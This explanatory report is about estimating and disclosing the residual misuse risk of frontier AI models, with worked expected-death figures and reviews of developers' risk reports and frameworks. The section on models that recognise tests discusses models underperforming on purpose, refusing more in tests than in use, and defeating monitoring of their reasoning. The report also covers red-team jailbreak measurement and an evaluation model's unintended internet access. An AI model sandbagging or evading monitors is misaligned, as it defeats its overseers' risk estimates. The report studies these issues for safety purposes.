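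This example uses invented figures. It assumes 50 attempts a year, a 1 per cent chance that each succeeds with the model, a 0.1 per cent chance without it, and 1,000 deaths per success. With no safeguards, the model adds 50 × 0.009 × 1,000 = 450 expected deaths a year, which is the inherent risk. If the safeguards defeat 95 per cent of attempts, the residual risk is 22.5 expected deaths a year.

If there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody steals the weights and every safeguard is lost as a result, and the other inputs are unchanged, the estimate rises from 22.5 to 0.98 × 22.5 + 0.02 × 450, or about 31.

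| Attempts the safeguards defeat | Added deaths a year, without theft | Added deaths a year, with a 2% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 450 |
| 80% | 90 | 97 |
| 95% | 22.5 | 31 |
| 99% | 4.5 | 13 |
| 100% | 0 | 9 |

Without theft, improving deployment safeguards from 95 to 99 per cent prevents four-fifths of the remaining deaths. Theft would still cause nine deaths a year even if those safeguards were perfect. At 99 per cent, it accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining risk, so this developer should probably spend any additional money on security.

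The estimate of 31 expected deaths also applies only to the first year, because the developer can't recover a stolen copy. If the 2 per cent chance of theft recurs every year, the chance that somebody has the weights reaches nearly 10 per cent by the fifth year, and the expected deaths for that year rise to about 64.

The expected 22.5 deaths a year are an average over many years, in most of which the model would add no deaths. It would add about one successful attack every 44 years, and that attack would kill 1,000 people. The developer would therefore learn very little from a decade without an added attack. Such a decade would have a probability of about 80 per cent if the developer's estimate was right, and about 40 per cent if the true risk was four times as high.

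The estimate also depends on what "without the model" means. Suppose a rival's poorly protected model would already give an attacker a 0.8 per cent chance of success. If the developer uses that figure for p0, its estimate falls from 22.5 deaths to 5, even though its own model and safeguards have not changed. Google's factor about other models would enter the calculation here. A careful developer would report both estimates.

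### Measuring how well the safeguards work

Of these inputs, e is the easiest to measure, because a developer can pay a red team to try to get dangerous help from the model and record how often it succeeds. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes how its members do this. Tests of a single safeguard show where it is weak, while tests of the whole system come closer to what an attacker would face. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. They may also provide the model's weights or raise the limit on queries, so that the estimate errs on the side of caution.

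If a red team sends 300 dangerous requests and gets no help with any of them, the safeguards could still be letting through up to about 1 per cent of such requests, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To support a claim that the safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of them, the team would need about 3,000 requests without a success, and those requests would have to resemble the ones real attackers send.

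A single refusal is especially weak evidence. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal now and a dangerous answer later. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) therefore proposes a measure of how likely a model is to produce a harmful reply, regardless of the reply it gave in the test. If a model gives dangerous help in 3 per cent of its replies to a prompt, a tester who tries the prompt once will probably record a refusal, but an attacker who tries it 50 times has a 78 per cent chance of getting help at least once.

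The effort an attacker needs is therefore more informative than a simple pass rate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could measure it. Experts first write harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to know. Each red-teamer then tries to get the requests answered, and the developer plots the number answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unprotected model's answer).

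Account bans need a different method, because red-teamers who were really banned would spend less of their time looking for jailbreaks. Instead, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team tries to get past the identity checks to find out how long the penalty should be. Experts then adjust for methods that the testers can't legally use, such as buying a stolen identity.

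The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours it tested. The extension is a weak point because a red team that found nothing in 200 hours might have found a jailbreak in the next ten. Clymer and colleagues recommend that testing continue for as long as the model is in use, perhaps through a bug bounty, because the public will also keep searching for jailbreaks.

### When two layers fail together

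A developer can't simply multiply the miss rates of a model's refusals and its classifier, because the same disguise may get a request past both. Two layers that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests will together miss 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they miss the same requests.

The correct calculation multiplies the share of requests that gets past the first layer by the share of those requests that gets past the second. In the worked example, without theft, a combined miss rate of 1 per cent leaves 4.5 deaths a year, and a rate of 10 per cent leaves 45. If the first layer misses 10 per cent of requests and the second misses 40 per cent of those, the combined rate is 4 per cent, which leaves 18 deaths a year.

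Safeguard layers are likely to fail on the same requests when they have something in common. If a developer trained its classifier on the same examples of dangerous requests that it used to train the model's refusals, for instance, both would have the same gaps. Three layers that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests would let through one in 1,000 if they failed independently, but one in ten, the same as a single layer, if they all missed the same requests.

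The remedy, fairly simple in principle, is to test the second layer only on requests that defeated the first, or to have the red team attack the complete system. The developer should also look for events that defeat every layer at once, such as theft of the weights or a universal jailbreak (a trick that turns any dangerous question into one the system will answer).

### From effort to expected harm

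If the red team finds that an attacker needs 60 days to get past the safeguards, the developer still has to estimate how many attackers would give up. Clymer and colleagues do this with an "uplift model". It covers novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) and counts only serious attempts that take more than two weeks.

The formula for the yearly risk is R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt. Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The integral gives the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates R with no model available and again with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the uplift.

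The formula represents safeguards as a delay. For example, a hypothetical attacker who sends ten useful requests a day to an unprotected model might reach a 1 per cent chance of success after 30 days and 300 requests. If he needs another 60 days to evade the safeguards for those 300 requests, he reaches the same 1 per cent chance after 90 days. If half of all attackers would work for 30 days but only one in 20 would work for 90, the safeguards reduce the number who reach that chance of success by 90 per cent. This calculation produces the share e, which the developer had to supply in the simpler formula.

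This is a better picture of misuse than a fixed percentage, but it requires some strong assumptions. Attempts must be independent and evenly spread over the year, the model must help only by saving time, and attackers must make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. Independence looks the most doubtful, since one attacker who posts a good jailbreak online helps the others.

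Clymer and colleagues partly deal with this problem by simulating a sudden universal jailbreak that makes every safeguard useless. In their example, the risk climbs gradually because attackers need time to use the new help, and it takes three months to exceed the developer's limit. A developer that promised to fix its safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The three months come from example settings in what they call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A month would be far too slow for an attack that took only a few days.

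### Expert estimates and quantitative risk models

Developers rely on threat modelling for inputs that red teaming cannot measure, such as how many people want to carry out a biological attack. Specialists work out who might attack, by what route and with what resources, and then estimate the numbers.

Errors in these estimates multiply. Suppose the developer in the worked example could be wrong by a factor of five about the number of attempts, three about the added chance of success, and five about the deaths per attack. It estimated 22.5 deaths with safeguards that defeat 95 per cent of attempts, but the true figure could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 1,700. All three errors are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction, so modellers often use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each input from its plausible range and calculates the result. It repeats this thousands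 of times to show how widely the results vary.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built quantitative risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has four main inputs: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They divided each attack into steps and asked for the chance that each step would succeed if the previous one had, to avoid wrongly treating connected steps as independent.

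Researchers first estimated the yearly losses from cyberattacks with little or no use of AI. To estimate what AI adds, they used two tests of hacking ability: Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They asked experts how much an AI system that could solve a particular task would help an attacker. A developer can use these estimates to turn a test score into a change in expected losses. The method stops working once a model can solve every task, because a more capable model would get the same score.

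Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. A single ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so the human experts covered only that one. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

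In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI, but they were lower for top-level espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suggest this is because the simulated experts thought AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, and because they often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline estimates. If the narrower ranges caused the drop, the lower figure for espionage reflects the estimation method more than the effect of AI.

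For the ransomware scenario that both groups covered, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' estimates of the chances of success differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities. One expert seems to have ignored the baseline they were supposed to start from, and gave a figure about a third as large.

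In the human experts' results, the average loss exceeded the loss in at least three-quarters of the simulated cases, because a few very large losses raised the average. A developer that reported only a typical outcome would leave out much of the risk.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so their results describe inherent risk, and a developer would need to add its own estimate of what gets past the safeguards. For now, the exercise is mainly useful because it lets two experts who disagree identify which input they disagree about, which they couldn't do if both had only called the risk "moderate".

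*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) attempts something similar for chemical and biological weapons by converting a model's answers into expected casualties. The method gives 568.17 expected casualties a year from the nerve agent sarin for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, after fine-tuning that weakened its guardrails. The calculated chance of success is 0.82 per cent, while human raters estimated 0.5 per cent. If casualties are proportional to that chance, the raters' figure would reduce the total to about 346.

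Such inputs can't support anything close to five significant figures. The total also looks too high, because anyone has been able to download small models of this kind for years and no wave of sarin attacks has followed. A few quiet years can't rule out a rare disaster, as the worked example showed, but they are reason to doubt a method that gives hundreds of casualties a year for such a weak model. The comparison between models may be more useful than the total. The altered model did slightly worse on ordinary academic tests, yet its answers about weapons still produced a measurable threat, so a developer that looked only at general ability would have missed the danger.

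### What a safety case adds

A safety case combines the tests and estimates into a single argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two forms. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot give dangerous help. Once a model has that ability, the developer needs a control case, arguing that the safeguards keep attackers from using it.

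The example by Clymer and colleagues is a control case. Its main claim is that the safeguarded model does not raise the risk above a chosen threshold, such as a number of expected deaths a year. Three claims support it:

- Helping novices along one particular route is the only way the model could push the risk above the threshold.
- The safeguards and the promise to fix problems within a month keep the risk from that route below the threshold.
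- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is in use.

The developer divides these claims into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For instance, it argues that its tests were cautious because the red-teamers were more skilled than ordinary novices, had at least the same resources, and earned large sums for success.

If the threshold in the worked example were 30 deaths a year, the developer would pass with its estimate of 22.5 but fail if it included theft. However, the published example's evidence that nobody will remove the safeguards is mostly a statement that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to do so. A real developer would need much more evidence, because many groups might want to steal its weights.

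The example uses expert assessment as evidence in at least six places. The format shows a reviewer where these judgements are, although it does not remove them. She could accept the red-team results, reject the estimate of how many novices would try, and ask for a new calculation. She could not challenge a specific estimate in this way if she were given only a general statement that the safeguards are adequate.

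Safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more broadly in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers mostly try to justify a finished model at the moment of release. Industries such as aerospace and nuclear power instead build a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement. An aircraft engine is safe because of the choices its engineers made throughout the design, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. They warn that the AI researchers' approach could produce "paper safety", documents that merely approve a decision already made.

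Clymer and colleagues partly meet this objection, since the developer in their safety case keeps testing after release and restricts access if the risk rises. But they say little about choices made before release, such as whether to remove dangerous material from the training data. A developer that had removed it could argue that even a successful jailbreak would give an attacker less help, and this would still have some force if the model were stolen. Including such choices would therefore strengthen the safety case, though it would also make it longer.

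### Which inputs are measurements?

Very few inputs are pure measurements. The table below divides the inputs in the worked example into what a developer can observe and what it has to judge.

| Input | What the developer can observe | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Banned accounts, blocked requests, past attacks | How many attackers it never noticed, and how many more a better model would attract |
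| Share the safeguards defeat | Red-team results, reported jailbreaks, detection rates | Whether real attackers are as skilled and patient as the testers |
| Chances of success with and without the model | Capability tests, and trials that compare people with and without the model | Whether success in a test would lead to a working weapon |
| Deaths per success | Records of past attacks and outbreaks | How far the harm would spread and how well society would respond |
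| Chance of theft | Simulated break-ins and security audits | Whether a determined state would try, and whether it would succeed |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, so experts can't base these judgements on settled science.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a sensitivity analysis, which shows which inputs affect the estimate most. Suppose a developer knows that its safeguards defeat between 94 and 96 per cent of attempts, but the number of attempts could be anywhere from 10 to 250. The estimate ranges from 18 to 27 deaths if only the safeguard figure varies, and from 4.5 to 112.5 if only the number of attempts does. Another month of red-teaming would hardly narrow the estimate. The developer would do better to study who its attackers are, even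 though that research is harder and less exact.

### Models that recognise tests

The measured inputs are also less reliable than they look, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Clymer and colleagues include the claim that this does not happen among those the developer they describe must defend. Part of their evidence in May 2025 was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests.

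That evidence is weaker now. *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi, October 2026) reported that Google's new model recognised tests much more often, though the evidence was mixed on whether this affected the results. A model can recognise a test and still behave normally, so recognition alone does not make a result wrong, but the developer has to show that the model would have behaved the same if it had not recognised the test.

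The errors could be large. If the model in the worked example did badly on purpose in capability tests, the developer might put an attacker's chance of success at 0.2 per cent when it was really 1 per cent, and so estimate the inherent risk at 50 deaths a year instead of 450. If the model refused more often in tests than in real use, the developer might think its safeguards defeated 95 per cent of attempts when they defeated only 90, and the remaining deaths would be twice its estimate.

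The problem is probably worse for capability tests than for red-teaming, because exam-style questions are easy to recognise, while a red-teamer posing as an ordinary customer is much harder to tell from a real attacker. Results for separate classifiers and identity checks should also be more reliable, since they don't depend on whether the main model recognises a test.

The developer can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat such monitoring when it has an incentive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. The developer can also compare test results with records of real use, but for a dangerous ability those records become available only after release. If doubts remain, the developer should raise its risk estimate as well as widen the range, because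 a model that recognises a test is more likely to look too safe than too dangerous.

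## How often do developers publish residual risk as a number?

The leading developers rarely publish a number for the risk that remains after safeguards, even with a wide range around it. Under MANAGE 1.4, an organisation should document that risk for the people who acquire and use its system. The developers' nearest equivalents to this documentation are their frameworks, risk reports, and the system cards that describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic rates the remaining risk in words, while OpenAI and Google mostly rely on which threshold a model has reached. The numbers they do publish usually describe how severe a disaster would be or how a model scored on a test.

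### Anthropic's ratings

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report under version 3 of its policy. The report covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and rates four risks with current safeguards in place.

| Risk | Overall rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research speeds up a field so much that it upsets the balance of power or creates new dangers | "Very low" |
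| People with few resources obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Better-resourced groups create a new type of chemical or biological weapon | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

These words put the risks in a rough order, but the executive summary doesn't say what probability each word stands for. One reader might take "very low" to mean one chance in 1,000 a year and another, one in a million. For severity, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and deals elsewhere with the numerical definitions in laws. NIST defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and the ratings give a figure for neither. Even so, Anthropic says on its policy page that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

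Anthropic then concludes from these ratings that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because all four risks are low and continuing keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. This conclusion depends on how large the risks are. Suppose the benefits would save 10,000 lives and a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. The company would pass the test if its work raised the chance of catastrophe by less than one in 10,000 and fail if the increase was larger, but "very low" could describe either increase.

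One figure does concern likelihood. In explaining why it prioritises sabotage, Anthropic says it is most concerned about sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by a relative 50 per cent or more. A 50 per cent increase would take a 10 per cent chance to 15 per cent, or a 0.1 per cent chance to 0.15 per cent. Anthropic gives this figure in a footnote without a starting probability, so it ranks sabotage against other dangers without showing how large any of them is.

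The summary has a single overall rating for each threat, and it is also unclear whose risk that rating describes. For each threat, Anthropic assesses the marginal risk of its own systems and what it calls the absolute risk, the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. In the earlier example of five developers with no strong safeguards, one developer's marginal risk was 0.2 percentage points, while the absolute risk in Anthropic's sense would be 10 per cent, so the two figures could differ by a factor of 50.

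METR reviewed the section on automated research with access to five passages that Anthropic had redacted, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the section did not adequately support a rating of "very low", though that doesn't mean the risk was high. If a specialist with the redacted text could not derive the rating from the evidence, an ordinary reader is unlikely to. The public version also has an appendix whose title is redacted, so readers can't tell what it covers.

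### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates individual models, and for much of 2026 the rating stayed at "very low" while the risk it described rose. In February, Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". In April, it called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for its previous models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, gives the same rating but says the risk is higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports no new concerning alignment properties.

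The comparisons show whether the risk rose or fell, but not by how much. If "very low" covered everything below one in 1,000, the risk could rise ninetyfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,100, without changing the rating.

The two lowest ratings are also easy to confuse. The summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 originally described their alignment risk as "low". On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low", to match the body of the document. The error would probably have been easier to notice if the ratings had been numbers, such as one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000.

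Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon also rose, though not above "low". It says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence than before, because models now score too well on the best tests for the results to be informative. But the February rating was "very low", so either that rating rose too or the post misstates one of the two.

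The August document contains something close to a formula for residual risk. As thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards would fail to prevent. For the pathways it examined, it separates three kinds of misalignment and splits the risk from each into three factors:

R = Σ P × H × U

P is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm left unmitigated. Anthropic argues for each part in words. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for testing to miss.

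| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or harm | Chance of mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, but with less confidence | Likely |

Readers can't calculate residual risk by multiplying "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely". Suppose two readers agree that pervasive misalignment would kill a million people if nothing stopped it. One takes "very unlikely" to mean one in 100 and assumes that half the harm would get through, which gives 5,000 expected deaths. The other assumes one in 10,000 and a fifth of the harm, which gives 20. Both accept Anthropic's whole argument, but their estimates differ by a factor of 250.

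Thezvi accepts the formula but doubts its usefulness, since nobody knows how to measure the terms. That is a fair objection to treating the result as precise, but the formula still helps critics identify which factor looks wrong, as thezvi does with mitigation. He points out that in one evaluation a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only in a later review that followed the events at OpenAI. A record of failed detection like this could be a starting point for estimating U numerically, although Anthropic may monitor evaluations less closely than its ordinary work.

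In its final step, Anthropic argued that the risk from the pathways it examined was very low, then rated it "low" instead because of increased uncertainty, which it described as an abundance of caution. But greater uncertainty can raise the expected risk. If a developer is 90 per cent confident that the chance of a disaster is one in 10,000, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it is one in 100, its overall estimate should be about one in 900, which is 11 times its central guess even without any added caution.

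### The contractor conversations

The Next Web considers another disclosure in the August document more serious than the misalignment rating. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors, which numbered about 133 million. In February, before it noticed the gap, Anthropic had included real-time classifiers among its safeguards when it rated the risk from known types of weapon as "very low but not negligible".

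A numerical estimate would have let readers judge how much this mattered. In the worked example of a biological attack, safeguards that defeated 95 per cent of attempts reduced expected deaths from 450 a year to 22.5. If 2 per cent of attempts came through an unprotected channel, the figure would rise to about 31. But the company has some record of its contractors, so they might account for only one attempt in 1,000, which would bring the total to about 23. Readers could have debated that share if they had been given numbers, but the two verbal ratings show only that the risk went up.

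Outside review might have helped with this. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4 included reviews by an internal team and by METR. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a section on external review, but thezvi reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not request such a review for the August document.

### Numbers for severity but not likelihood

OpenAI uses two numerical definitions of serious harm. Its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework also counts single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count only under the second definition. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently from the laws that the newer document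 addresses.

The difference would matter a lot if OpenAI published a probability, because smaller disasters are generally more common than larger ones. A one-in-1,000 chance of an incident that kills 50 people is much less alarming than the same chance of one that kills thousands. But neither definition sets a maximum probability for such an incident.

OpenAI says it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for three of its risk categories: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework contains none of these estimates. OpenAI promises to document its risk assessment results in a model report and to publish details in system cards or elsewhere, but it could keep that promise without publishing the probabilities.

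OpenAI may not mean a percentage. It says it estimates these risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", which describe what a model can do. OpenAI says its tiers quantify capabilities, but no tier has a numerical limit. A tier is also closer to a measure of inherent risk than of residual risk, because a model's tier doesn't depend on how many attackers its safeguards stop.

Google DeepMind similarly gives a goal for residual risk rather than a measurement. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of the companies' 2025 frameworks notes that Google DeepMind designed its safeguards process to keep residual risk "at acceptable levels". Its example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached no critical capability level for weapons, cyberattacks or AI research but set off an alert for cyberattacks, so Google tested it more often and brought safeguards forward. These results are useful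 for understanding the model's abilities, but they don't show how likely an attack is with those safeguards in place.

xAI is the most willing of the large developers to commit to figures. Its August 2025 framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, limits the model to answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also sets a maximum dishonesty rate of one in two on MASK, a test of honesty. A model that was dishonest 49 per cent of the time would therefore pass. The Institute found that xAI had tied neither limit to a particular threat or safeguard, so it is hard to say how much danger a model at the limit would pose.

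The table compares these figures with others from the developers' documents.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Severity |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Severity |
| xAI, August 2025 | Under 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; under 1 in 2 on MASK | Behaviour in a test |
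| Meta, April 2026 | 80 per cent of weapons questions handled safely, and 40 per cent under attack | Behaviour in a test |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A rise of 50 per cent or more in the chance of catastrophe | Relative likelihood, with no starting point |

To estimate expected deaths, a reader could take a severity from the first two rows and a rough measure of the safeguards from the third or fourth, but would still have to guess how many people will attempt an attack and how often they will succeed.

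### Independent scores

The most detailed outside assessment comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that argues for quantitative risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores on each criterion could range from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (the highest possible standard). One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

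| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% | 54% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. For risk analysis, that score is only 39 per cent, the lowest of the four groups, so companies could not fix this weakness just by copying one another.

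No company scored above 22 per cent on setting a risk tolerance, which is part of the analysis group. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI got 10 per cent on that criterion because it defined severe harm partly in numbers but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company described a process for choosing a tolerance or showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within one. Google DeepMind got half marks on that last criterion for explaining why particular abilities call for particular levels of security.

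NVIDIA scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but Stelling and colleagues found no apparent link between these scores and specific scenarios. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high. Its framework scored highest for prioritising risks but lowest overall.

These scores measure what the frameworks contain, not how safe the companies are, so a company with excellent private estimates would score badly and one with a poorly chosen public limit could score well. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead.

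SaferAI chose criteria that reward numerical limits. Low marks on those criteria show that companies don't set such limits, but not that they should.

The assessment is also partly out of date because it used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and an earlier version of Meta's framework, which did not yet include the 80 and 40 per cent figures. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index still found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

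### Should developers set numerical limits?

Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for an explicit limit. Without one, a developer sets its risk tolerance implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can't easily examine an unwritten choice. An explicit limit also makes it obvious when a developer weakens its standards. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a change from "acceptable" to "appropriate" weakened a standard, but they could see that a company that raised its limit from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 now accepted ten times the risk.

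Supporters often point to aviation, which also sets limits on events too rare to observe directly. Regulators in the United States and Europe expect an aircraft manufacturer to show that any one type of failure that could destroy an airliner would happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer can't test a new aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the design and the failure rates of individual parts.

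The main objection is that AI developers don't have comparable failure rates. An aircraft engineer can repeatedly run pumps until they break, but nobody has a record of how often novices with a capable model succeed in making a weapon. Cohere raised a similar objection when it excluded some risks from its framework, arguing that studies of their likelihood lacked mature methods and clear threat models. Anthropic had similar trouble with capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute quotes the company as being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons.

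A number can also look more reliable than it is, as the estimate of 568.17 casualties a year from a small open model did. In the worked example of a biological attack, plausible estimates ranged from 0.3 to 1,700 deaths a year. A limit of 30 would fall well within that range, so a developer that wanted to release its model could easily choose assumptions that put the estimate below the limit.

These objections count heavily against a single figure, but much less against a range. A developer could publish a range from 0.3 to 1,700 and say which assumptions produce each end. The range might look foolish, but it would show the uncertainty that "low" conceals. The developer has to decide about the release whether or not it publishes a range. If it goes ahead, it has judged the risk small enough, and a critic can reasonably ask what "small enough" means.

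Developers could also use ordered categories with numerical boundaries. These suit a developer that can't tell one in 2,000 from one in 5,000 but is fairly sure that the risk is nearer to one in 1,000 than to one in 100,000. MIT FutureTech uses bands of this kind for severity, the highest of which starts at a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. A developer could do the same for likelihood by defining "very low" as, say, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 a year, and "low" as the next band up. Anthropic already has the verbal categories and would only need to add the boundaries. Choosing a band would still involve judgement, but readers would know what range the company had claimed.

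Some researchers outside the developers publish probabilities. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts judged that, on current trajectories, 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If the chance is the same each year, that is at least about 2 per cent a year for each of the 18.

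The survey doesn't contradict Anthropic's "very low", because the experts considered AI in general and many more kinds of harm, while Anthropic rated its own systems. The experts could also all be wrong. But if Anthropic had published even a rough numerical range, we could ask how much of the gap comes from the difference in scope and how much from disagreement about the danger.

### Who needs to know?

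A downstream acquirer in MANAGE 1.4 might be a software company that builds a medical assistant on a frontier model, and the end users would be the doctors who ask it questions. Both need to know how often the model makes mistakes and what they shouldn't use it for. A system card can include much of this information.

Most victims of a biological attack would be neither downstream acquirers nor end users of the model, and they might live in a country where the developer has no customers. A hospital that finds the residual risk too high can buy a different model, but that doesn't protect its patients from an attacker who uses the first one. MANAGE 1.4 gives an organisation no reason to write its documentation of residual risk for those patients.

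Attackers are among the end users, so a developer that told every end user exactly which jailbreaks still worked would increase the risk it was describing. This is a good reason to redact the details of weak safeguards, as long as independent reviewers can see them. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the overall estimate, since an attacker would learn very little from being told that a model adds 22.5 expected deaths a year rather than 4.5.

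Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, so it reaches people outside the two groups that NIST names, which is more than MANAGE 1.4 requires. However, the outsiders who could do most with the information often need a number. Suppose a health ministry could spend $50 million a year on preparations that would halve the deaths from an attack that would otherwise kill 10,000 people. If the chance of an attack is one in 100 a year, the preparations would save an average of 50 lives a year, at a cost of $1 million each. If the chance is one in 10,000, they would save an average of one life every two years, at a cost of $100 million. The ministry would probably go ahead in the first case and spend the money on something else in the second, but it could not tell from a rating of "very low" which case it was in.

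## Who formally accepts the residual risk?

Somebody has to decide that the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead, whether the developer estimates it at 22.5 deaths a year or calls it "very low". In US federal information security, one official makes that decision by signing a document and is accountable for the consequences. Frontier developers describe at length how their staff assess the remaining risk, but most are much vaguer about who accepts it.

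### How a federal agency accepts a risk

A US government agency needs a senior official's authorization before it puts an information system into use. NIST describes this procedure, the Risk Management Framework, in Special Publication 800-37, whose latest known revision is the second, from 2018. The framework is older than the AI RMF and covers the security and privacy of information systems in general.

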